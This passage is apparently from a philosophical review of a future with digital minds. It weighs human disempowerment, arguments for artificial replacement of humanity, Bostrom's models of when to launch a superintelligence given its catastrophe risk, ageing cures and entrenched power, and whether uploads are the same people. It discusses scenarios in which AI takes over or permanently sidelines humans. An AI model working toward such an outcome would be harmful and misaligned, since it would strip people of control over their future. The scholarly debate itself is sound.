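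MacAskill notes that moral progress may depend partly on new generations growing up with different views. If people design the minds that come after them to share their own values, they could lose that source of change, even without a dictator. Bostrom and Shulman therefore advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that remove the will to reverse them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist all change except through a few processes its founders approve of, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

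If digital minds could amend the settlement, they could remove the humans' protection, but letting only humans amend it would give a tiny minority control over the laws of trillions. The Senate rule suggests a way to avoid both problems, because it requires consent only from the state that would lose its vote. Humans could likewise have a veto only over changes to their own guarantees, with everything else open to amendment. Most mistakes could then be corrected, but humans might still give up their guarantees if far more intelligent minds set out to persuade them.

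### Comfort and influence

A veto of this kind would mainly protect people's welfare. An arrangement protects their influence only if it makes the future depend on what they want.

| Arrangement | Main threat it answers | Does it protect welfare? | Does it protect influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on copies | Lost wages | Yes | No |
| Reserved share | Lost wages, robbery | Yes | Only over what humans buy |
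| Keeping the Earth | Numbers, votes | Yes | Only on Earth |
| Limits on copying | Numbers, low wages | Partly | Yes, while humans remain numerous |
| Shared votes | Votes | Indirectly | Yes |
| Fast delegates | Speed | Slightly | Yes, for those with something to bargain with |
| Enhancement | Speed, poor judgement | Yes | Slightly |
| Delay | All of them, for a time | Until it ends | Until it ends |

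Digital minds could afford to protect human welfare almost indefinitely, since it might cost each of them $2 a year. But protecting human influence would restrict what they could do with their own lives. Under vote-sharing, a billion digital minds would have 0.01 per cent of the vote, so they would have a strong reason to change that rule as soon as they could.

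## Whether it would be bad for biological humans to lose influence

People might keep their welfare but lose their influence. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) says people suffer domination when somebody has illegitimate power over them, incapacitation when they can no longer build good lives, and disenfranchisement when humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. He mostly leaves open how bad each is.

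Sienicki and Sienicki describe something close to disenfranchisement on its own, in which humans stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose their influence over civilisation's direction. For example, the residents of a human town two centuries after the post-human transition might be healthy and rich. They choose their own work, marry whom they like, and elect a council that runs the schools and buses. Digital minds decide everything else, including which new minds to create and what happens beyond the Earth, and the residents' opinions have no effect on those decisions.

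### Living well without a say

On one view, biological humans who lost their influence would be no worse off as long as their comforts were safe, because influence is only worth having as protection against people who might take those comforts away. Most people already live with little influence. A voter in a country of 100 million has almost no effect on national policy and even less on the rest of the world, and few people think this ruins their lives.

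The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks people in such a position could be unfree even if nobody ever harmed them. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) starts from a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that a kind owner's pet is still a pet. He relies on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, which holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to respect the other's interests, even if it never does. On this view, a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can challenge its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it.

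Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which free citizens pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Residents who had to keep digital minds in a good mood would fail it. Sparrow thinks those minds would have to be unable to harm anyone, not just certain never to want to, for residents to be free. He doubts that people could impose such a limit on a far more intelligent mind.

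In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) objects that Sparrow's argument also gives us a reason to hope that God does not exist. God could interfere whenever he chose, and nobody could overthrow him or meet him as an equal. Anyone who would welcome God's existence must therefore reject one of its premises. Some people would accept the conclusion instead, including the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote that he hoped there was no God.

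The comparison with God also helps to separate two complaints about domination, one about having lower status and the other about the risk of being harmed. A perfectly good God would never turn on people, so only the complaint about status remains, and many believers don't feel it. Digital minds, however, might turn on people. This suggests that much of what people dislike about domination is the risk, which is a worry about welfare.

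Real communities give some evidence of how much people mind having no vote in a more powerful legislature. Washington, D.C. has a higher average income than any American state but no voting member of Congress. Its licence plates carry a slogan protesting this, and in 2016 about 86 per cent of its voters supported becoming a state. Jersey, a rich island of about 100,000 people in the English Channel, has its own assembly but no seats in the British Parliament, and few islanders seem to want any. One difference is that Congress taxes Washingtonians and can overturn their laws, as it did with a new criminal code in 2023, while Parliament mostly lets Jersey govern itself.

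If these places are typical, people mainly want a say in decisions that affect them. The residents of the human town would want a say over the oxygen in their air, but perhaps not over the laws in a distant star system. But islanders who want to vote in Britain can move there, whereas the town's residents might have to upload to gain influence elsewhere.

Even with an unbreakable guarantee of their welfare, the residents would be unable to help shape the future, which some people value. The philosopher John Tasioulas, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, argues for an ethics of AI that values fair procedures and participation as well as good outcomes. A resident who thought of a better way to treat digital minds could publish it, but it would change nothing. No human could ever again help bring about a moral reform, as the campaigners against the slave trade did. This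 would be a loss, though most people would probably accept it in return for a long and healthy life.

Losing control of one's own affairs would be much worse. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes "happy slaves" who let an AI system choose their dinner, partner and vote, and argues that their lives would lose any coherent meaning. The residents avoid this because they still run their own town.

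Freedom from domination is also a poor argument for keeping humans in charge of everything. If eight billion humans could veto any law that trillions of digital minds wanted for themselves, the humans would dominate the digital minds. Sparrow sees a deep tension between AI's freedom and ours. His argument fits better with giving humans a veto over changes to their own guarantees, or a territory of their own.

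### How much welfare a resource can buy

The case for humans giving up influence starts from efficiency. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick argued against utilitarianism by imagining "utility monsters", creatures that always gain more from a sacrifice than the victims lose. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could be real utility monsters, which they call "super-beneficiaries".

In their example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. Over a whole year:

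digital life-years per human life-year = 10 × 12 = 120

Moving energy from humans to digital minds would produce 120 times as much welfare if a digital year were as good as a human one, and 360 times as much if it were three times as good.

Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason why digital lives might be better than biological ones. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal or mating improves them nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, and designers of digital minds could correct the imbalance.

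They reach similar results on other theories of welfare. If welfare consists of getting what you want, a mind that only wants there to be at least fourteen stars takes almost no resources to satisfy, though this may be a reason to doubt the theory. If welfare includes achievement and friendship, digital minds could pursue longer projects and keep more friends than humans can.

The essay *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two possibilities. A single digital mind might benefit more than a human would, or many digital minds might benefit more in total. The difference matters to people who think that many weaker claims can't together outweigh one person's very strong claim. But the distinction is less clear for fast minds, since one mind running 120 times faster than a human could experience as many years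 of life as 120 minds running at human speed.

At present, biological humans would be far more energy-efficient than uploads. The 2026 memo's central estimate is that an upload would need about 20,000 chips. At up to 700 watts each, the chips would draw up to 14 megawatts, about as much as 6,000 people use on average worldwide. Efficiency would have to improve around 700,000-fold, or by nearly 20 doublings, before the energy one person uses could run 120 uploads. AI systems might need much less energy, but it is less clear that they would have any welfare.

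Suppose that efficiency did improve that much. The energy that supports eight billion humans could then support 960 billion digital minds, so supporting one human would mean forgoing 120 digital minds. A strict utilitarian wants the greatest total welfare and doesn't mind who has it. Utilitarian arguments for giving money to the poor weaken as the poor become richer, because each extra dollar does less good. But if the next dollar can always create another mind, it doesn't do less good than the last, so a strict utilitarian would keep moving resources from humans to digital minds until no humans were left.

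Shulman and Bostrom agree that a simple utilitarian would hand over everything and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful", but they favour a compromise that reserves a share for humans. They cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argued that humans have a reason not to create beings whose claims would override human claims. His argument depends partly on how much people already alive count compared with minds that may never exist.

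### Stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller defends replacement without relying on strict utilitarianism. His paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) assumes that people will be able to give artificial minds every morally relevant trait that humans have, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.

Most people think it would be wrong to wreck the climate for our own profit, even if the people who later suffered would not have existed otherwise. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept a duty, or at least a strong reason, to make future generations much better off when doing so requires little sacrifice from us.

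He mainly argues that because our choices determine who will exist, avoiding harm to the far future must mean not choosing a worse-off population over a better-off one, rather than leaving particular people no worse off. Avoiding harm in this sense is hard to distinguish from choosing the better-off population. He adds that many policies do some harm in the far future, so if distant benefits could not make up for that harm, we would have to reject even very good policies.

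Shiller concludes that if artificial children would live much better lives than human children on the same resources, we should have them instead until humanity dies out. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. People who wanted human children could still have them. He leaves open whether replacement is a moral obligation, but calls it "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

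Some people object that hardship gives human lives their depth. Shiller replies that designers could build the right amount of hardship into artificial lives, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had already produced that amount. Others would rather cure human flaws than replace humans, but he thinks starting from scratch would be easier, and human bodies would still need farmland. In response to the argument from diversity, he suggests that artificial minds could vary more than humans do. A few small human communities could also survive.

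The weakest part of the argument may be the claim that we would lose little by being replaced. Many people want human grandchildren, and want humanity to continue after that. Shiller compares such attachments to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. But if they count as real interests, people would lose a lot if humanity were replaced.

Letting people choose would also make extinction unlikely, because voluntary replacement works only if every group like the Hutterites agrees to it. About 50,000 Hutterites are alive today. If they returned to having nine children per family while everyone else had artificial children, and they had enough land, they would number more than eight billion after eight generations, or about 200 years.

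In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher makes the gentler case that artificial descendants could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. This is a reason to have successors, but not to get rid of humans. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), support for the idea that AI should succeed humanity has been growing. Some supporters explicitly oppose harming humans, while others have tried to found a religion that worships AI.

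### What digital minds might decide

Caviola points out that digital minds might reach Shiller's conclusion even if they shared our values. He imagines a group of humans who could live good lives only if society spent a trillion dollars on them. People would help up to a point, but might eventually decide to let the group die out humanely. He offers this as an illustration and does not endorse it. On his reasoning, an upload of a generous person could favour replacing humans without becoming less generous.

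He also gives reasons why digital minds might keep humans around. They might feel obliged to look after their ancestors, respect humans for having created them, or find humans interesting, as people would find a living mammoth. They might follow laws and norms that protect humans, as many people respect a monarchy they could easily abolish. And if they were rich enough, supporting humanity might take less than a ten-millionth of their resources.

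Abundance would not persuade a strict utilitarian, who would still object to forgoing 960 billion digital lives, however small a share of the total. It would persuade minds that also cared about other things. Family feeling might fade quickly if digital minds went through 33 generations a year, but laws and norms might last longer because each generation can teach them to the next.

### Loyalty, rights and dignity

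Humans could refuse to step aside without claiming that they matter more than digital minds, just as a mother can feed her own child before two hungrier strangers without thinking that her child matters more than they do. The philosopher Bernard Williams, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. He thought the only question left for a human would be which side to be on.

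Shulman and Bostrom warn that racists have also appealed to loyalty to their own kind. States do favour their citizens over poorer foreigners, but if the reason is that we owe more to people who share our lives, we might owe more to a digital colleague than to a human stranger on another continent. Loyalty to biological humans is especially hard to defend when it excludes uploads. A woman who uploads would still be her brother's sister, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have equal moral status, whatever they are made of.

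A mother may feed her own child before strangers, but she may not take the strangers' food to do it. Loyalty can likewise justify humans in keeping a share for themselves, but it is a much weaker justification for ruling over others.

An appeal to rights is a stronger reply to the strict utilitarian. Many people think that giving away everything you own is admirable but not required, and that it is wrong to take other people's property because somebody else would enjoy it more. But these rights don't rule out Shiller's plan, since it takes nothing from anyone by force. Ruling it out would require a right that belongs to humanity as a group. The Genocide Convention of 1948 comes close to recognizing such a right, because it forbids imposing measures intended to prevent births within a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, but a people who freely chose to have no children would not be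 violating it.

Other critics fear that post-humans would undermine human dignity. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thought that equal dignity rests on a special quality shared by all humans, which he called "Factor X", and that giving up this idea would be dangerous. Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that dignity can mean either moral status or excellence of character, and that post-humans could have both. He compared Fukuyama's worry to treating our moral circle as an oval with a fixed area, which must shrink in one direction if it stretches in another. But Western societies have extended full status to men without property, women and non-white people without taking it from anyone else.

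Bostrom is probably right that one group can gain moral status without another losing it, but the total amount of influence is more or less fixed. When women gained the vote, men kept their full moral status but lost roughly half of their share of the votes. Similarly, humans and post-humans could have equal dignity even if post-humans gained nearly all the influence. Pettit's eyeball test suggests that such a large gap in power might eventually damage equal status too.

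### Facts, values and consciousness

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Engineers could measure how much energy a digital mind needs, and people could observe whether digital minds keep promises that people cannot enforce. Evidence could not settle whether humans may favour their own kind, whether many small claims can outweigh one large claim, or whether taking part is valuable when it changes nothing.

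Whether uploads would be conscious is a question of fact, but there is no agreed test for it. If they felt nothing, a galaxy full of uploads that seemed happy would contain no happiness, and replacing humans with them would be a total loss. This could happen without any conflict. People might upload one after another, reassured by friends who had already uploaded and reported feeling fine, until nobody was left who felt anything.

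An upload's claim to be conscious is weak evidence that it is, because it would make that claim if its original would have. David Chalmers has a better argument for upload consciousness. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. She will go on saying that red looks as vivid as ever. If consciousness needs living cells, either her experience fades while she sincerely denies it, or it vanishes when the surgeons replace one particular neuron. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that a sufficiently detailed copy would be conscious. The philosopher Ned Block disagrees and thinks consciousness may require biology. Even if Chalmers is right, his argument covers only close copies of brains and is little help in judging whether AI systems built differently are conscious.

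A strict utilitarian could favour replacement despite serious doubts. In the earlier example, digital minds produce 120 times as much welfare as humans if they are conscious and none if they are not:

expected welfare compared with humans = 120 × chance that they are conscious

This exceeds 1 whenever the chance is above about 0.8 per cent. At 1 per cent, replacement would look better on average, even though it would have a 99 per cent chance of destroying everything of value. Most people would refuse that gamble, with good practical reason, because humans could wait for better evidence but could not easily undo their own extinction. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that digital minds would suffer, in which case their efficiency would make things worse.

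Shiller accepts that doubt about artificial minds is reasonable, especially doubt that we could ever know whether we had created one. But he thinks it is risky for strong opponents of replacement to rely on such doubt, because a better understanding of consciousness might remove it and leave the moral question unanswered.

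## Whether the first generation to escape ageing matters morally

Waiting for better evidence would cost lives too, because about 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI or digital minds could cure ageing, some people alive today might become the first "immortals". The word exaggerates, since it means only that they wouldn't die of ageing. The philosopher John Harris (2002), in *Intimations of Immortality*, stresses that accidents, infections and wars could still kill them. If their yearly risk of death stayed the same however old they grew, then:

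life expectancy = 1 ÷ yearly risk of death

Harris cites an estimate that people would live 1,200 years if their risk of dying stayed at that of 11-year-olds. Whether the first generation to escape ageing matters more than others depends on how much its survival counts, what it would control, and what it would owe to people who refused the change or couldn't afford it.

### What a second of delay costs

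In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many lives are lost while the energy of stars goes unused. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion biological humans, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If the people were software, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

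This looks like an argument for hurrying, but Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could last for even one billion, then:

value of 1 percentage point less extinction risk = 1% × 1 billion years = 10 million years

Lowering the risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of 10 million years. On this total view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, it hardly matters whether people alive now escape ageing. There are eight billion of them, and a delay of less than a thousandth of a second would lose more lives than that.

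The essay also considered a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, usually those alive now or bound to exist. Someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age before a cure arrived. More than twenty years later, Bostrom worked out how the two risks balance.

### Forty years against 1,400

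In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, if only the interests of people alive today count. He compares people alive today to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

In his simplest model, the average person has about 40 years left. A successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone at once. Compared with never launching, launching now lengthens the average life if:

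(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

risk < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%

The result depends heavily on how much extra life people get and how much they value it. If success added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent. If people valued each year 3 per cent less than the one before, a life expectancy of 40 years would be worth about 18 years to them, and a life expectancy of 1,400 years would be worth about 33. The break-even risk would then be 44 per cent.

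The model assigns no value to influence, so the launch would count as a complete success even if humans lived for 1,400 years under digital minds that never consulted them.

The choice changes if people can wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting lowers the risk at launch, but some people die in the meantime. According to Bostrom's formula, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to:

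best risk at launch = (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r)

Here m0 is the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40), m1 is the yearly risk afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research shrinks the risk of catastrophe. Cutting that risk by 10 per cent a year gives an r of about 0.105. If the risk is already below the best level, people should launch at once. The figures in the table are based on a 50 per cent chance that launching today would kill everyone.

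| Yearly cut in the risk | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile when research is very slow, and people don't need to wait long when it is very fast. At 5 per cent a year, waiting raises the average remaining life from 700 years to 774, although about a fifth of people alive now would die before the launch.

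These waits are probably too short. The model uses a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, or 200 million deaths. The real rate is lower, at about 0.8 per cent or 62 million deaths, because most people with decades left to live will die towards the end of that time. At the real rate, the wait in the 10 per cent row would roughly double to nearly 20 years, or somewhat less after allowing for the death rate rising as the population ages.

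Bostrom's more detailed models let the pace of safety research vary, and he expects it to be fastest just after researchers have a working AGI to study. In these models, the best course is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing the system, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Better medicine would justify a longer wait. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year delay would carry a smaller risk of death than a ten-year delay does now.

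All of this depends on how much a year of research improves safety, which nobody has measured, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In the paper's main scenario, developing AI at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Doing safety research first could cut this to 8 per cent, but only if the research is productive enough to make AI safe before a rival catches up.

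### Objections to the gamble

One reader based an objection on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Suppose that launching a superintelligence would certainly kill 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42 (3 per cent of 1,400), but most people would still find the deal horrifying.

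The simple model treats this deal as equal to a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies. But anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the gamble is worse, because the 3 per cent who survived the deal would number 240 million, roughly the population of the world in Roman times, and could have descendants.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when the risk would be acceptable. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to advance. The lottery would also leave people with extremely unequal lives, even if everyone had the same chance beforehand. His critic answered that large risks, such as the 32 per cent in the table, are also acceptable under the later models.

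The distinction between killing people and letting them die matters somewhat if nobody controls the technology. It matters much less if a company or government knows the odds and decides to launch, because that decision imposes the risk on billions of people who never agreed to it.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), who is 58 and would himself gain from a cure for ageing, makes consent central to his criticism. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He also argues that Bostrom misdescribes what living people want. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would be appalled by the question and would not name even 1 per cent.

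Bostrom argues that people's love for their grandchildren is a reason to wait and their love for their grandparents is a reason to hurry, so the two roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this covers only relatives who are already alive, while he and many others also care about people who will live later. Another critic points out that the models leave out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

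Bostrom replied to such criticism that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He studies it as one part of a more complicated ethics. His earlier papers treated the impersonal view the same way, which judges outcomes by the total good in them, regardless of who enjoys it. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said he had postponed the impersonal analysis, perhaps permanently.

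That omission matters because even a little concern for future people can reverse the result. Someone who valued a future life at a trillionth of a present one would still count 10^23 future lives as worth 100 billion present ones, more than ten times the number of people alive. But a view on which such a tiny weight settles the question is hard to trust too, and most people don't seem to hold it.

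*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports an unpublished survey of 198 members of the British public. Asked to choose between possible worlds, 69 per cent preferred 2 million people living for 100 years to 64 million living for 75, although the larger population would have 24 times as many years of life. The preference for fewer, longer lives began to reverse once people were living for 150 years. The survey was small and the populations were imaginary, but the results suggest that the public would reject both the view that only existing people count and the view that only the total counts.

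### Old and young

People who cared only about their own survival would still disagree about when to launch. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 10 years left should want to wait four months, and someone with 60 years left nearly 13 years. Real 20-year-olds could safely wait much longer, because few of them will die in the next few decades.

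Bostrom adds that people who are sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain from a launch. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, it should therefore hurry more. But people disagree about whether the old count among the worst off, since they have the fewest years left but have already lived the longest.

The "fair innings" argument in medical ethics holds that everybody is entitled to a normal lifespan, perhaps 70 years, and has a weaker claim to life-saving treatment after that. Harris objects that most people don't think of their lives as a race with a fixed finishing line. Nelson Mandela was over 70 when he left prison, and on the fair innings view he had already had his share of life. *Healthcare Priorities* cites another objection, by the philosopher Christine Overall, that some old people have missed out on much of what makes life good, often because of racism,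 sexism or disability discrimination.

Bostrom thinks extra years seem less valuable after 70 mainly because people now spend them in poor health. But he also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up at most one month of a year of life to spend the rest of that year in excellent health.

These are good reasons to think that a 75-year-old has as strong a claim to a cure as a 20-year-old, but they don't entitle her to risk the 20-year-old's life to get it sooner.

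### A majority that could last 970 years

The first generation to escape ageing might be a negligible share of everyone who ever lives and still determine how the rest live. If 10^23 people live later, even a slight effect on how well their societies treat them would outweigh anything that happened to the first eight billion. So on the total view, this generation's choices can be extremely important even though its survival is almost irrelevant.

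In the Forethought essay that describes an AGI enforcing a constitution, MacAskill argues that death has always limited how long any group can hold power. He imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The real Stalin died in March 1953, and within a month his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners.

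Immortals could also keep power lawfully. Suppose the human population stayed at eight billion and everyone had a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Deaths would fall to under six million a year, and births would have to fall to the same number, from about 130 million now. After 40 years, fewer than 3 per cent of people would be under 40. Half of the first generation would still be alive after about 970 years (1,400 × ln 2), so until then it could outvote everyone born since.

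Many offices change hands only because their holders age. The nine justices of the United States Supreme Court can serve for life, and a seat has opened about once every two years since 1789. If justices never retired and had a life expectancy of 1,400 years, a seat would open about once every 156 years. With the same life expectancy, governments would collect inheritance tax on a fortune once every 1,400 years instead of once a generation, while the fortune kept compounding.

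Old ideas might last longer too. *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* quotes the sociologist Steve Fuller, who thinks breaks with past thinking have often needed new generations "unburdened with the experience of their elders". There is some evidence for this in science. The economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that after 452 eminent life scientists died at the height of their careers, researchers who had never worked with them published about 8 per cent more in the dead scientists' fields.

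But people also change their minds while they are alive. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 70 per cent in 2021, far too fast for the deaths of older people to explain most of it. Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality alone gives nobody control of the world, since many immortals could compete with each other. He adds that it doesn't keep values stable either, since firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members and their values still often change.

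Hanson is right that a long life isn't enough to control the future. But the immortals in the example would also have votes, offices and property, which they could use to keep out newcomers even if their own opinions changed. For example, an old majority might become more liberal about marriage but still be unwilling to give up its houses.

Harris considers a drastic remedy he calls "generational cleansing", in which a society would decide how long people should live and make sure they died on time to make way for others. He can't see how anyone could reconcile this with respect for life. He thinks that even programming a person's cells to start ageing again after 1,000 years would be like giving that person a slow poison.

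He also suggests taxing immortality or limiting how many children immortals may have. Limits on births would prevent overcrowding, but they would also preserve the old majority for longer. Fixed terms of office and a yearly tax on wealth would address entrenchment more directly, without requiring anyone to die. The United States has limited presidents to two terms since 1951. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* points out that institutions such as marriage have adapted to longer lives before. But the first generation would have to vote for limits on itself, and it might be more willing to do so before it gets used to permanent power.

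Biological immortals might not hold power for long, because digital minds could outnumber and out-think them. Members of the first generation who upload would be better placed to keep power, especially the earliest, whose copies might fill most jobs. Long lives could still help biological humans preserve a settlement with digital minds, since the people who negotiated it would still be alive to insist on its terms.

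### People who refuse or cannot pay

A cure for ageing would probably be expensive at first. Harris expects "parallel populations" of mortals and immortals, even within rich countries. *Too well to die; too ill to live* reports similar fears of a two-tier system in which people with higher incomes live longer, healthier lives.

Harris doesn't think unfairness is a good reason to ban the treatment. If twins have cancer and only one can be cured, doctors should treat that one. He also doubts that anyone could separate life extension from ordinary medicine. A treatment that prevented heart disease, cancer and dementia would lengthen people's lives, and it would be hard to tell patients that they must die at 50 because the only available cure would let them live to 300.

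In the example of the twins, one twin's recovery doesn't harm the other. But a mortal could be worse off because her neighbours were immortal, if they bought up the land and never left their jobs. This is a reason to restrict what immortals can do with their extra time rather than to deny them the treatment.

Harris argues that saving a life is the same as postponing a death. If so, a society that pays for heart surgery should also pay for life extension for people who can't pay for it themselves. It should cover as many of them as it can afford and choose them fairly. Prices may fall, but people can die before they do. Effective drug combinations for HIV arrived in 1996 and cost more than $10,000 a year. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a version for $350 a year, but by then millions of people had died without treatment, most of them in Africa.

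People who refuse life extension have a different claim, which is to be allowed to age. The bioethicist Leon Kass, quoted in *Should we treat aging as a disease?*, urged people to "resist the siren song of the conquest of aging and death". Doctors already respect an adult Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion, even if she will die without it, though courts often order transfusions for children. The same principle would let adults refuse life extension for themselves but not deny it to others. Whether parents could refuse it for their children is a difficult question.

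Refusal doesn't protect anyone from the risk of a failed launch. For a person who would still have 40 years left after a successful one, with no better health or income, the sum becomes:

break-even risk = 1 − 40 ÷ 40 = 0

Any risk is too high for her, and for anyone who couldn't afford the treatment. If only a tenth of people received it, average life expectancy would still rise to 176 years (0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40). The break-even risk based on that average would be 77 per cent, even though nine people in ten would gain nothing. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends on a promise that everyone can have the treatment, as well as on hopes about how well it works. Those who would refuse it also need to share in the other benefits, or they would be risking their lives entirely for other people.

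### Would uploading save anyone?

Bostrom's figures assume that medicine repairs people's bodies. If people escaped ageing by uploading instead, the benefit to those alive now would depend on whether an upload is the same person as the original. On the total view, a happy upload counts whoever it is, so this question hardly matters, but it is crucial on the person-affecting view. If the upload is a new person with the memories of someone who has died, uploading saves nobody, and the death rate is no reason to hurry towards it.

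According to psychological theories of personal identity, a person survives as long as someone has her memories and character, connected to her earlier life in the right way. An upload could meet that condition. According to biological theories, a person is a living animal, so she dies when technicians slice up her brain. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 54 per cent of philosophers thought that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would be death, and 27 per cent thought that the person would survive.

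Suppose a scanner could copy a woman's brain without harming it. She gets up from the table, and an upload with all her memories wakes in a computer. If she learned that she would die that evening, she would probably not feel that she had escaped death. It is hard to see why she would be any safer if the scan itself had killed her.

Two people can't both be identical to one earlier person, but the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that strict identity isn't what matters in survival. If psychological continuity matters instead, having an upload could be about as good as surviving. Replacing neurons one at a time might reassure more people, since a copy would never take over at a single moment, but existing methods of mapping a brain don't work this way.

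Harris discusses a related problem, in which Methuselah lives so long that he passes through three selves, A, B and C, and C remembers nothing of A. An upload running 1,000 times faster than a human would face this problem within a year. Harris argues that A still has reason to go on living, because A wants to become B, and B will want to become C. He adds that people care about their grandchildren without being identical to them. This makes it reasonable to want an upload to exist after one's death, but as Harris accepts, caring about a later self doesn't show that one has survived.

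Somebody unsure whether she would survive uploading could wait until she was dying. If she had a destructive scan at 40, with 40 years left, she would risk losing all of those years. In her last week she would risk only a few days, so even a small chance of surviving as an upload might be worth taking. Waiting would not help people who die suddenly, or those who need to upload early to compete for work.

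Lawmakers would have to decide whether a woman's upload was the same person as her while philosophers still disagreed. If they treated the upload as the same person, she would keep her house and any lifetime appointment, and nobody would owe inheritance tax. If they treated the upload as someone new, the house might go to the original woman's brother. If there were 10,000 copies, each would have an equally good claim to be the original. Lawmakers could let the uploads share her property but require them to give up her offices, which would limit entrenchment without settling whether they were the same person as her.

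They would also have to be fair to people who believe that uploading is death. A woman with that belief wouldn't expect to keep her influence by uploading, because she thinks the upload would be somebody else. If jobs or votes depended on uploading, she would have to choose between losing them and what she believes is death, so it would be wrong to say that she had freely chosen to be left behind.
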